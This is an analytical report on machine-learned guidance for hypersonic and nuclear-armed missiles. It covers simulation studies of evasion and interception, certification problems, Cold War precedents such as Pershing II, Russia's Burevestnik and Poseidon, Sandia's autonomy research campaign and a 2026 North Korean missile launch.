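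Rastgoftar tested the idea on a simplified powered vehicle. The simulation treated it as a single point that could climb, descend and change speed but not turn left or right. The safety guarantee applies to a grid of representative conditions approximating continuous flight. If the real vehicle behaved differently from the model, the list of safe actions could be wrong.

*Flight Envelope Protection for a Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Using Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) addresses that weakness more directly, without reinforcement learning. It simulates a generic glider designed by the German Aerospace Center. A filter checks each steering command and changes any that would take the glider outside its limits. When the glider's measured behaviour departs from the model, the filter narrows the range of commands it allows. The simulated glider stayed within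 its limits even though its controller had inaccurate aerodynamic data. The study assumes that another system has already chosen a sensible route, and its guarantees depend on a simplified model of flight around one speed and altitude at a time.

Hand-written rules can therefore provide some of what engineers want from machine learning. A filter like this could in principle also check the commands of a learned program. It would keep the vehicle intact by holding it within its heat and load limits, but it would not prevent it from flying to the wrong place.

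### The Nanjing paper

*Anti-Interception Guidance for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (August 2022) is the best-known study of learned guidance for avoiding interceptors. It was written by Jiang, Nan and colleagues at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which has close links to China's aerospace industry. They divided existing methods into manoeuvres planned in advance, routes around the defences, and active evasion of an approaching interceptor. They argued that none of these suited a real engagement, because the glider would know too little about the interceptors or lack the computing power to respond. They proposed training a neural network by reinforcement learning and claimed that it could calculate evasive commands fast enough for a glider facing several interceptors.

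Researchers tested the proposal in computer simulation, not in flight. Such a test can show that a program has learned to escape the interceptors its designers modelled, but not how it would perform against a real defence, whose operators might fire in a different pattern or change tactics after the first miss. A real glider would also have to detect a small, fast interceptor despite the heat around its own sensors before it could react, whereas in a simulation researchers can give the program the interceptor's position.

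Four years later, the paper drew the attention of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of Air University. In *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, Osborn (2026) thinks the Chinese military is probably exploring such methods to counter American missile defences. He writes that "much" of a glider's manoeuvring is programmed before flight, and that no evidence confirms that China has used the Nanjing method in the DF-17 or the DF-27.

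The closest thing to evidence Osborn found was a September 2025 article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which credited the DF-17 with "stronger defense penetrating capability". He thinks this might refer to learned evasion, but says the newspaper could be exaggerating. He is right to be cautious, because the phrase could equally describe a faster glider or a better fixed route.

Osborn gives no source for his statement about pre-programmed manoeuvres, and he acknowledges that little public information exists about how gliders are guided. The statement is plausible, because a stored route needs no sensor to spot interceptors and is easier to test. But it is one analyst's judgement, and several of his references on American defences lead to his own journalism. The lack of evidence about the DF-17 and DF-27 also has limited weight, because a programme kept secret might leave no public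 evidence.

He doubts that the method is ready for use, for several reasons. One is that an AI system may fail on anything missing from its database. This concern applies more to image recognition than to reinforcement learning, which produces its own training data in a simulator. A learned steering program may instead fail on anything its simulator leaves out.

Osborn's criticism of the simulated opponent is more convincing. He points out that the Nanjing researchers did not specify which defences their interceptors belonged to. Besides its new tracking satellites, the United States is developing a Glide Phase Interceptor meant to hit gliders before their final descent. A program trained against older interceptors might do badly against this one. Osborn also suggests that an interceptor could feed the glider's network misleading signals, and that defenders could use their own neural networks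 to follow the glider's turns.

### Learned control for interceptors

Research on the defender's side is at least as advanced. *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) simulates the last part of an interceptor's flight towards a manoeuvring hypersonic target. It compares three controllers, the software that moves the fins to carry out guidance commands. The first is a standard autopilot with settings that engineers worked out in advance. The second is an autopilot with the same structure, but a learned program adjusts its settings during the flight. The third is a fully learned controller that replaces the autopilot. All three receive commands from the same conventional guidance rule, so the study covers learned control, not learned guidance.

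The three performed almost equally well under ideal conditions. Gaudet then made the target evade, introduced small errors into the aerodynamic model, and simulated the slight bending of the incoming sensor signal by the interceptor's nose cone. Under these conditions, the fully learned controller hit the target 95% of the time and the standard autopilot 70%. A hit meant passing within 25 centimetres, because such interceptors destroy the target by collision.

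| Simulated conditions | Standard autopilot | Assisted autopilot | Fully learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate aerodynamic errors | 66% | 77% | 93% |
| Large aerodynamic errors | 60% | 70% | 84% |
| New starting conditions | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| New starting conditions and one unfamiliar type of evasion | 58% | 54% | 92% |
| New starting conditions and another unfamiliar type of evasion | 42% | 47% | 70% |

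The last two rows show results against targets that moved in ways not included in the learned programs' training. One type of evasion made no difference to the fully learned controller, while the other cut its hit rate from 92% to 70%. It still did much better than the standard autopilot, so it had learned more than a set of responses to familiar moves. But the drop on the second type could not have been predicted from the results for the first, and a real opponent would look for evasions that work.

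Gaudet calculates that a defender would need about two and a half standard interceptors to match the 5% miss rate of one with the fully learned controller. If each standard interceptor misses 30% of the time, the chance that all of them miss is 9% with two and about 3% with three. The calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If the target's evasion defeats the first interceptor because of a weakness in the autopilot, it may defeat the next for the same reason, and the defender would need more interceptors.

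The simulation also made the task easier than it would be in combat. It gave every controller the target's exact relative velocity, although Gaudet notes that having to estimate this significantly affects performance. The target's moves were drawn at random and did not respond to the interceptor. Studies of evading gliders share this weakness, because their programs also trained against opponents that could not learn from them. The Nanjing results and Gaudet's cannot show which side would win, since the two studies used different simulators and opponents. They do show that an attacker who adopts machine learning cannot count on defences staying the same.

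### The gap between simulation and flight

Programs that do well in a simulator often do worse on real equipment. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) reviews a related field, in which programs learn to control the air flowing around a vehicle or through its engine. All the hypersonic studies it covers had been done only in simulation. The causes of trouble it lists include sensor noise, delays, and controls that respond less precisely than the simulated ones. A program that trains on an inaccurate model of the airflow also learns that model's errors.

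Improving the models requires better data, but no single ground facility can yet reproduce all the conditions of hypersonic flight, according to *Beyond classical similitude* (2026). Engineers combine ground tests that reproduce some of those conditions with a small number of flights, most of them secret. Secrecy also leaves the open literature incomplete. For example, Gaudet's references include a 2026 report on deep learning for hypersonic weapons that the US government does not release to the general public.

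Machine-learned guidance has moved from simulation to flight on slower aircraft. The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified to test flight software. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin used billions of simulated missions to train a program to evade missiles. Students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School then flew the program on the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The company said that the skills learned in simulation carried over well to the real aircraft, but it published no success rate.

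The test aircraft, the X-62A, had protections that a glider would lack. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in this kind of flying because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A therefore carries safety pilots who can switch the program off, though they never had to do so in the earlier dogfighting tests. The Air Current reported that a separate safety system, proven in the 1990s, also monitors more than 200 limits. Because the jet returns after a flight, Lockheed's engineers could compare the flight with the simulation, correct the program and send up a new version within hours. A glider normally ends its flight by hitting the ground or the sea, so flying each corrected version would require another missile.

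With so few flights, engineers have little chance of catching rare failures. A weapon that fails 26% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of completing ten test flights without a fault. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million faultless trials. A simulator can run that many, but more runs will not reveal a failure if the simulator leaves out the condition that causes it.

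### Certifying a learned controller

Civil aviation regulators have been working on this problem for years and are still not finished. In 2026 the European and American regulators had issued only initial guidance on certifying AI, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). EUROCAE, the European body that writes technical standards for aviation equipment, published its first statement of concerns about AI in 2020, according to its web page *WG-114*. Its standard for machine learning is still a draft, due at the end of 2026, and it expects to publish in June 2027 an analysis of what that standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Weapons designers are not bound by these rules but face the same technical problem.

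One way to avoid relying on test flights is to prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly for every input within a given range. Researchers have done this for a network that tells aircraft how to avoid collisions. But *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes such proofs as impractical for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of available tools in which none could both reach a definite answer in every case and handle large networks.

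A steering network might be small enough for such a proof, but the proof would cover only the commands that the network gives for each set of readings. To prove that the glider would arrive safely, engineers would also need an accurate model of the vehicle and the air, which they lack. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting supported by the US National Science Foundation, calls for new ways to certify learned controllers and recommends using pilots or operators who can override them, although nobody could override a glider's controller in the last seconds of flight.

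Gaudet defends learned controllers by pointing out that engineers cannot fully prove the safety of the standard autopilot either. Their proofs apply to a simplified model of the flight, which is least reliable at hypersonic speeds. Engineers already rely on large numbers of simulations before a flight test, and they could test a learned controller the same way. He also proposes a compromise in which engineers would use the assisted autopilot but limit how far the learned program could change the settings, so that the existing stability checks would still apply. This would sacrifice some accuracy, since the assisted autopilot hit 77% of the time under moderate aerodynamic errors and the fully learned controller 93%.

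Nuclear weapons have stricter rules. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, revised 2022) applies to software that handles the data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. Under the manual, reviewers independent of the developers should find the code "intelligible and easily audited", and a program must not be able to change its own instructions. A network that engineers froze before launch could meet the second requirement, but the first would be much harder to meet. The manual counts parameters and data files as software, so reviewers would have to examine the network's learned numbers, and they could read every one without knowing how the weapon would behave.

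These rules do not cover all steering software. The manual lists flight control systems among the outside equipment whose data the critical software has to check. A learned program that only moved the fins might therefore avoid the strictest review, but a program that chose the aim point or confirmed the weapon was in the right place before the warhead could detonate would probably face it. If a processing error or software failure makes the weapon's location unreliable, the manual requires the software to prevent arming. That protects against failures the system can detect, but a learned program could produce a wrong position while running normally and trigger no error.

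The manual already lets programmes apply for exceptions, and its rules may also change. Segura reported in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists had met in 2025 to rewrite the manual, partly to give weapons programmes more flexibility. The Air Force expected to publish the new version that year, but the 2022 text was still in circulation in July 2026. Neither version would bind Russia or China, which set their own rules for the gliders that carry, or may carry, nuclear warheads.

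## Nuclear missiles that already guide themselves

Nuclear missiles have corrected their own course in flight since the 1950s, using programs whose rules engineers wrote by hand. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes such programs as structured sets of if-then rules, which often improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in unfamiliar ones. These missiles provide the closest thing to an operational record for nuclear weapons that steer themselves. The closest precedent for autonomous guidance in the final phase of flight is the American Pershing II, whose manoeuvring re-entry vehicle used radar to find its aim point.

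### Steering by the ground and the stars

A cruise missile flies for hours, so its estimate of its position drifts a long way unless something corrects it. In the 1950s American engineers developed a radar that compared the ground with stored maps, for use in a nuclear cruise missile called the Mace. Later nuclear cruise missiles measured the height of the ground beneath them and compared the rises and dips with an elevation map. The computer used the best match to calculate how far the missile had strayed, then steered it back to its planned route. The method works badly over water or flat plains, where one stretch resembles another, so planners had to choose routes across distinctive ground that they had already mapped.

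A submarine's navigation system never measures its position and heading perfectly, and its missiles start with the same errors. An error of a hundredth of a degree in direction would put a warhead about a kilometre off course after 7,000 kilometres. Some submarine-launched missiles, including the American Trident, therefore sight a star once they have climbed above most of the atmosphere. The missile's computer compares the star's measured direction with the direction expected if the missile is on course, and corrects for the difference. These corrections end when the missile releases its warheads, which then fall without steering.

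| Missile | What the computer worked out in flight | What people fixed before launch | When it corrected its course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain-matching cruise missile | Its position, from the height of the ground | Target, route and elevation maps | At intervals over several hours |
| Star-sighting submarine missile | Its error in position and direction | Target and star data | Before it released its warheads |
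| Pershing II | The warhead's distance from its aim point | Target and reference images | During the final descent |

In each case the computer estimated a position and corrected an error. None of these programs compared several possible targets and picked one.

### How Pershing II found its aim point

The US Army began fielding Pershing II in West Germany in 1983. Mentzer, whose laboratory had long tested the missile for the US military, describes how it worked in *Test and Evaluation of Land-Mobile Missile Systems*. Mapping specialists prepared radar images of the target area from a digital map, and the system loaded them into the warhead's computer during the countdown. As the warhead came down, its radar scanned the ground. The computer compared each scan with the stored image for that height and used the offset between them to determine which way to steer.

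Mentzer identifies two ways this could go wrong. If planners entered the wrong coordinates, the stored images would show the wrong place, and the warhead would home in on it accurately, missing the target by almost the full size of the planners' error. If the ground had too few features to produce a match, the warhead would fall back on its own measurements of motion and land with the accuracy of an ordinary ballistic missile.

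The laboratory studied satellite pictures and map data for every candidate target and rated how likely the radar was to find a match there. Military planners could use these ratings when they first assigned targets to the missile in 1984, so they had a good idea in advance of where the self-guiding warhead would work. Nobody could produce such ratings for a program that had to recognise a mobile launcher wherever it was parked.

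Army crews also regularly fired missiles picked at random from those on alert in Europe, after technicians had replaced the nuclear components with inert equipment. By 1972, these firings had shown that the accuracy of the older Pershing 1a changed with the seasons. The laboratory traced the problem to the early 1960s simulation behind the missile's aiming tables. The simulation treated the air above 100,000 feet as constant, but the upper atmosphere varies through the year, and so does the drag on a departing warhead.

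Hand-written software can therefore inherit a simulator's mistakes, just as a learned program can. Finding this one took years of real firings, and the Army could then fix it because engineers could see which calculation was wrong. A glider programme with a handful of test flights and a network nobody can read would have neither advantage.

### What Soviet leaders feared

In 1979 NATO decided to place 572 new American missiles in Western Europe: 108 Pershing IIs and 464 nuclear cruise missiles. NATO leaders presented this as a response to Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and a way to negotiate their removal. Soviet leaders saw it as a threatening escalation, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

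The CIA memorandum *Answer on Pershing II* (December 1982) gives three reasons why the missile troubled Soviet officials more than its predecessor, including its range and the warning time it allowed. The older Pershing could not reach beyond the Polish border with the Soviet Union, while Pershing II could hit the western Soviet Union from West Germany. Its nominal range was 1,800 kilometres, but Soviet officials knew that the manufacturer had once claimed a potential range of 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach Moscow. Radars on the border would detect the missile only 8 to 10 minutes before impact, a warning the CIA considered essentially useless to the defenders.

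The third reason was that the manoeuvring warhead was accurate enough to destroy buried command centres, missile silos and stores of nuclear warheads. The CIA wrote that Soviet officials complained publicly about range and flight time partly because these worried them and partly to hide their concern about accuracy. If Pershing II could destroy the command bunkers, the Soviet Union might lose control of its forces in Europe, and its long investment in the bunkers would have been "in effect, wasted". The CIA added that Soviet leaders might connect the missile with other American plans and imagine a crippling first strike at the start of a nuclear war in Europe.

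This is an American official's reading of Soviet motives, written before the missiles arrived, but later testimony suggests the fear was genuine. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officials. The study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. The expected arrival of Pershing II was also one reason Soviet intelligence was watching for a surprise attack in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer.

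Comparing Pershing II with other American missiles helps show how much of this fear came from its self-guiding warhead. Submarine-launched missiles could already hit the Soviet Union with little warning, but in the early 1980s they were poorly suited to destroying deeply buried bunkers. The new cruise missiles were self-guiding, accurate and longer-ranged than Pershing II, but they took hours to arrive. Soviet leaders objected to them too, but such slow missiles were a less plausible way to kill commanders before they could respond. Pershing II was fast and accurate enough to do so.

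The self-guiding warhead therefore added a good deal to Soviet fears because it made the missile accurate. With an ordinary warhead, Pershing II would still have brought Soviet territory within range and cut warning time, but it would have threatened bunkers much less. Nothing in the CIA's account suggests that Soviet leaders minded that a computer steered the last part of the descent, or that they expected it to steer to the wrong place. An equally accurate missile without the radar would probably have frightened them just as much. The precedent supports the argument that better guidance can worsen a crisis by making new targets vulnerable, but offers little support for the argument that opponents will fear autonomy in itself.

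In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, agreeing to eliminate the Pershing II and all their other ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The first Pershing II unit stood down in June 1988, and the two sides had until June 1991 to finish. The treaty defined the banned missiles by range and basing, regardless of how they steered, so terrain-matching cruise missiles on ships and aircraft stayed in service. Mentzer credits the deployment of Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles with getting the Soviet Union to negotiate, though his laboratory had spent years making that deployment work. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

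### Why nobody can call a missile back

Unlike bombers, Pershing II and the other missiles described above could not be recalled after launch. The technology for stopping a missile in flight has existed for decades. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that test missiles carry a device that lets a safety officer destroy them if they go off course, but the nuclear-armed versions do not. In a 1971 agreement, the two superpowers promised to make every effort to destroy or render harmless any nuclear weapon they launched by accident or without authorisation. Frankel searched archives and questioned former officials, but found no sign that the US government had ever studied how to keep that promise for a missile already in the air.

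The Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, had opposed the idea of making missiles possible to disable in midflight because it worried that the Soviets might exploit this to destroy every missile. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a blog post by the company Amida, quotes this account from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

Frankel thought engineers could solve most of this problem. Each missile would respond only to its own long random number and accept only a few attempts, so an enemy would have almost no chance of guessing the number. Espionage was harder to prevent. He suggested dividing the codes among several centres so that no single theft could disarm a large part of the arsenal, but he admitted that nothing could eliminate the risk.

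Frankel also argued that quietly switching off the warhead would be inexpensive but not enough. The target country would still detect the incoming missile and might retaliate before it landed, so it would need convincing evidence that the weapon no longer existed. He therefore preferred to destroy most stray ballistic warheads in space, where the other side could see it happen. By then, commanders would also have had some minutes to decide.

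Frankel described the situation in 1990, but Fetter and Sankaran wrote more recently that American nuclear missiles cannot receive information after launch, which suggests that it has not changed. Adding a recall system to a glider would be even harder, because radio blackouts occur during the glide and the terminal phase leaves too little time. But leaders cannot recall today's missiles, so replacing written steering rules with learned ones would not take away a power they now have.

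### Burevestnik

Two Russian weapons could travel unattended for days, rather than minutes or hours. Burevestnik is a nuclear-armed cruise missile powered by a small reactor, and Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead. The lack of a recall order matters more on missions this long. A government has little time to change its mind about a missile that lands in ten minutes, but a war could end while Burevestnik was still in the air.

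In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) worked out the missile's size from Russian videos, using objects such as a fire extinguisher for scale, and then modelled its flight and engine. They conclude that it flies slower than sound and that its reactor could keep it in the air for days to weeks. In theory it could circle, map air defences and attack from an unexpected direction.

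The evidence that the missile can replan its own route is weak. Hecla and Kemp cite only informal statements by people close to the Russian military, which seem to indicate that it may use some autonomy to update its path in response to countermeasures. That could mean it calculates new routes on board, or only that it switches between routes stored before launch. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

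The Burevestnik's test record is poor but improving. By 2019 Russia had tested the missile at least 13 times, with two partial successes, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). In August 2019 an explosion killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Hecla and Kemp think a reactor accident occurred while a team was recovering a test missile.

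In October 2025 Russia's most senior general told President Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is an average of roughly 930 kilometres per hour, close to the speed Hecla estimated from modelling, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The match makes the claim physically plausible but does not confirm the distance. Norwegian officials confirmed that a test took place and the missile flew much longer than before, but they gave no figures.

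Putin then announced that testing was complete and ordered preparations for deployment. Yet in August 2026 tracking aircraft and support ships gathered again around Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic test site. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told The Insider that everything seemed to be in place for more flight tests. There appear to be no public reports of a launch since then.

Hecla doubts that the missile would be especially hard to intercept, since defenders regularly shoot down other cruise missiles. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, told the same reporters that the missile seemed "kind of useless". Both doubt its military value, but a missile that defenders can shoot down could still cause an accident.

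### Poseidon and orders after launch

Even less is public about Poseidon. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) calls it autonomous but notes that few details are confirmed. "Autonomous" may mean only that the torpedo has no crew or remote pilot. Its reported targets are coastal cities, which do not move, so it would need to navigate a long way underwater but not choose what to attack. It is unknown whether it can also detect and avoid pursuers.

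Putin said that a submarine had released a Poseidon on 28 October 2025 and that the torpedo's reactor had then started, according to TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025). Four days later Russia launched the Khabarovsk, a submarine that it says will carry robotic underwater weapons. Janes' *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025) described Poseidon as still in development and the October trial as a test of its separation from the submarine. A separation test provides little evidence about whether the torpedo can navigate across an ocean.

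Accounts of human control over Poseidon are confused. Defence Matters, a European news site, writes that the torpedo's guidance would rely on remote communications and onboard systems, but also that nobody could intervene after launch. If the torpedo can receive messages, intervention is at least possible. But seawater blocks most radio signals, so a deep-running torpedo would be hard to reach even if it had a receiver.

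If Russia wants Burevestnik to circle while leaders decide whether to attack, the missile must be able to receive an order. It might then be under closer human control after launch than Pershing II ever was, but an enemy might try to jam or imitate the order. Hecla and Kemp consider it possible for the missile to wait and strike at a preset time without a receiver. Nobody could then cancel the attack. Designers of an ordinary ballistic missile can avoid choosing whether to include a receiver because the flight is so short.

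Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that owners of uncrewed nuclear weapons could lose control of them or that hackers could take them over. They distinguish inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or human error causes an act nobody intended. A missile that strayed into another country after a day in the air would be an example of accidental escalation. They also expected governments to accept such risks most readily when they feared losing their ability to retaliate. This fits Burevestnik, which Russian publications describe as a response to American missile defences, although Hecla and Kemp add that its design does not rule out use in a first strike.

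### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear powers have accepted missiles that steer themselves without human intervention since the Cold War. People kept control by choosing the target and deciding whether to fire. A machine-learned program that only corrected the missile's path to one fixed point, as Pershing II's computer did, would leave both decisions to people.

The comparison is much weaker for a program that chooses among objects. Pershing II's stored images showed one place, and when the computer found no match, the warhead continued towards the same coordinates with less accuracy. A program that looks for a type of vehicle has no single correct location to fall back on. It may also be wrong while reporting high confidence, as in the US Air Force experiment in which a recognition program's estimate of its accuracy was too high.

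The older missiles also have a shorter safety record than their years of service suggest. They have flown only in tests and have spent long periods on alert, when the software that steers the final descent is inactive. No country has fired a nuclear-armed missile in war, so their guidance has never been tested against an enemy trying to deceive it.

Fixed targets also helped prevent attackers from destroying nuclear weapons by mistake, which could escalate a conflict. Planners who aimed a missile at a bunker could consider beforehand what it contained and how the other side might interpret its loss. A weapon that searched on arrival for launchers like those of China's DF-17, whose payload may be conventional or nuclear, could destroy a nuclear missile when its operators had meant to attack a conventional one.

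## Government research programmes and flight tests

As far as outsiders know, no country has fielded a glider that can search for its own target. The best-documented attempt to develop one is Autonomy for Hypersonics, a research campaign that the US Sandia National Laboratories ran until 2024. Sandia published the campaign's aims, budget and many of its difficulties. North Korea has published far less about the missile it fired on 3 October 2026, but it made the bolder claim that it had flown a strategic missile equipped with artificial intelligence.

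### Sandia's campaign

Sandia works mainly on nuclear weapons, but the campaign was meant for conventional ones. Sandia also designed the conventional glider that the US Army and Navy share, and every glider the United States has announced carries a conventional warhead. In *Autonomy for Hypersonics*, McEntire (2021) told a weapons conference that the work would "strengthen conventional deterrence". In *Autonomous Hypersonics*, an article for Sandia's annual report on computing, Lacy (2018) expected the results to be useful for other vehicles, including manoeuvring re-entry vehicles. Some of those have carried nuclear warheads, so the software could in principle be used in nuclear weapons, but there is no public evidence that it has been.

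According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Catch me if you can?*, the campaign cost $40 million over seven years. The money came from funds that Sandia can spend on research it chooses. The average cost was less than $6 million a year, or about 0.15% of Sandia's 2020 budget of $3.8 billion (Burns, Helmich and McEntire, 2020, *Progress at Sandia for the DoD Common Hypersonic Boost Glide Vehicle*).

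Lacy wrote that existing hypersonic vehicles could act on their own, but that they followed fixed rules engineers had programmed in advance and relied on satellite positioning for accuracy. The campaign sought vehicles that could adapt in flight if operators chose a new target, the target moved, unexpected defences appeared, or the air and the vehicle did not behave as forecast. Lacy admitted that such a missile "may sound far-fetched".

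*Efforts to Integrate Autonomous and AI Capabilities into Hypersonic Systems* (Roesler, 2020) divides the path to an autonomous hypersonic weapon into five stages. Roesler was the senior manager at Sandia who led its work with universities on autonomous flight.

| Stage | What people set before launch | What the vehicle works out in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-programmed | Target and flight plan | How to follow the plan |
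| Positionally aware | Target coordinates | Its position, largely from satellite signals |
| Position adapting | Initial target coordinates, which operators can update in flight | Its position, even without satellite signals |
| Target hunting | Approximate coordinates and a description of the target | Which object fits the description |
| Situationally aware | Not specified | A new flight plan, based on its own sensors, outside data and the experience of other vehicles |

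People could have more control over a position-adapting glider than over today's American nuclear missiles, which cannot receive new instructions after launch, but they would have less control over a target-hunting glider. Sandia's engineers described both as steps towards greater autonomy, so readers can tell little from the word "autonomy" alone about who makes the decisions.

The word "autonomous" has also been applied to weapons that use no machine learning. In *Researchers Work to Incorporate AI into Hypersonic Weapon Technology*, Roesler told R&D Magazine that hypersonic vehicles "are autonomous today" in the sense that they carry no crew and fly on autopilot. The glider Sandia flew successfully in 1985 was also autonomous by that definition.

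### Faster planning

Much of the campaign concerned flight planning before launch. A test flight takes weeks to plan, and Sandia National Laboratories suggested in 2019 that AI could produce a flight plan in minutes for a person to review and approve. *Hypersonics and Autonomy in Near Space* (Roesler, 2019) gave a goal of less than three minutes. After launch, the vehicle would adjust its course within milliseconds if conditions changed or the target moved.

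Sandia said that a person monitoring the flight could switch off these adjustments "at any time". This is believable only for parts of the flight before the terminal phase, because radio blackouts can block commands and the terminal phase leaves little time to intervene.

Faster planning could affect a crisis even if the glider's steering stayed the same. Officers who have a few minutes to plan, rather than weeks, may approve a plan without properly checking whether its route passes over a third country or seems to threaten the opponent's capital. The campaign included a project on this problem, and McEntire described the project as helping operators and commanders to understand, evaluate and change the computer's plans. A person would still decide whether to fire, but the quality of that decision would depend partly on how clearly the software presented the reasons for its plan.

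### Obstacles

In 2019, Roesler of Sandia listed limited training data, complicated rules and too little processing power among the research challenges.

Roesler illustrated the shortage of data with AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind that beat a professional player at the video game StarCraft II. Each version played the equivalent of up to 200 years of the game, which was possible because the game is its own perfect simulator, so whatever the program learned in practice also held in a real match. Roesler wrote that this approach "maps poorly" to complex physical systems such as hypersonic vehicles, which have no perfect simulator. He proposed building the laws of physics into the learning software so it would have less to learn by trial and error.

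McEntire pointed out that military target-recognition software has few examples to learn from, has to identify objects precisely from far away, and faces an enemy who wants it to fail. A company developing a self-driving car, by contrast, can collect huge numbers of labelled pictures of cars and pedestrians, taken at close range in fairly orderly surroundings. Sandia National Laboratories tried to make up for the shortage of examples with artificial images. Its *Autonomy for Hypersonics Mission Campaign* also lists a need for mathematical tools to assure that software trained on artificial data will be robust and secure.

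Sandia also hoped to cut 12 hours of calculation to one millisecond on a small onboard computer, a speed-up of about 43 million times. Learned programs might come closer to this goal than conventional ones, but engineers also have to check them. In 2019, Roesler still listed ways to ensure that neural networks behave correctly, both in simulation and during operation, among his long-term ideas.

Part of the campaign was defensive, like the interceptor simulations described earlier. In one project, researchers used reinforcement learning to study how a team of slower vehicles might stop a hypersonic attacker, even after losing some of its vehicles or part of its communications.

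### What Sandia has shown in flight

McEntire described a series of tests that new software would go through before engineers put it into a weapon. They would develop it in simulation, then fly it on a slow aircraft and finally on a sounding rocket, a small research rocket that can briefly reach hypersonic speed.

AFCEA's *Students in Sandia Program Evaluate Autonomy and AI for Hypersonic Applications* reported that student interns, who worked on the slower vehicles in this series, had developed two small drones as test platforms, one with four rotors and one with six. By September 2021, McEntire had reported "preliminary" hardware tests of reinforcement learning on fixed-wing aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories' *Ongoing Work*, a web page still online in 2026, lists a paper on learned guidance, which also concerns fixed-wing flight.

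Sandia National Laboratories' *A4H Abstract* (2021) reported that an automated mission planner and improved control software had moved on to customer-funded test flights. Burns and colleagues had listed the methods that the campaign passed to a weapons programme, which included ways to divide commands among the steering surfaces, adjust the controller as flight conditions change, and generate and simulate trajectories quickly. Engineers can do all of this with hand-written rules, and Burns and colleagues did not describe any of it as machine-learned.

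The publicised hypersonic flights provide no evidence that learned guidance has been tested in flight. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia supports hypersonic flight test* reports that the shared Army and Navy glider flew to "a designated impact point" in March 2020, so people had chosen the destination in advance. In October 2022, Sandia launched two sounding rockets carrying 24 experiments for the Army and Navy weapons, and one rocket spent about a minute above Mach 9. Sandia Lab News' *Successful sounding rocket campaign advances hypersonic weapon tech for Navy, Army* mentions navigation equipment and a new nose tip among the experiments, but not learned guidance.

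In March 2025 a Sandia glider was the target in a missile defence test near Hawaii. An American destroyer detected and tracked it, then simulated an interception. Sandia mentioned the autonomy campaign in the same announcement, which could easily lead readers to conclude that an AI-guided glider had flown, but it did not say that any of the campaign's software had steered the target.

By the end, Sandia described the results more modestly than the aims. Sandia News' *Advanced Science & Technology* credited the campaign with hardware and algorithms "that enable more precise control of hypersonic vehicles", but did not mention finding moving targets or avoiding defences. Other agencies had agreed to provide more than $40 million to continue the work, as much as Sandia itself had spent. The funding shows that these agencies wanted some of the results, but not which ones, and they may have wanted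 the conventional control methods. They may also keep later flights secret. On the public evidence, Sandia tested learned programs on slow aircraft and improved the software around hypersonic weapons, but has not publicly shown a learned program steering a glider.

### North Korea's announcement

North Korea fired its missile from the Wonsan area, on its east coast, at about 6:30 a.m. on 3 October 2026. Kim Jong Un watched the launch. About 12 hours later his sister, Kim Yo-jong, a senior official in the ruling party, called the weapon an "intermediate-range strategic missile" in a statement released through state media. State media said the next day that the drill was meant to demonstrate the reliability of the country's nuclear deterrent (The Express Tribune, *North Korea says Kim oversaw hypersonic missile drill*, 2026). Unlike Sandia's work, North Korea's claim concerned a weapon that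 the country associates with nuclear war.

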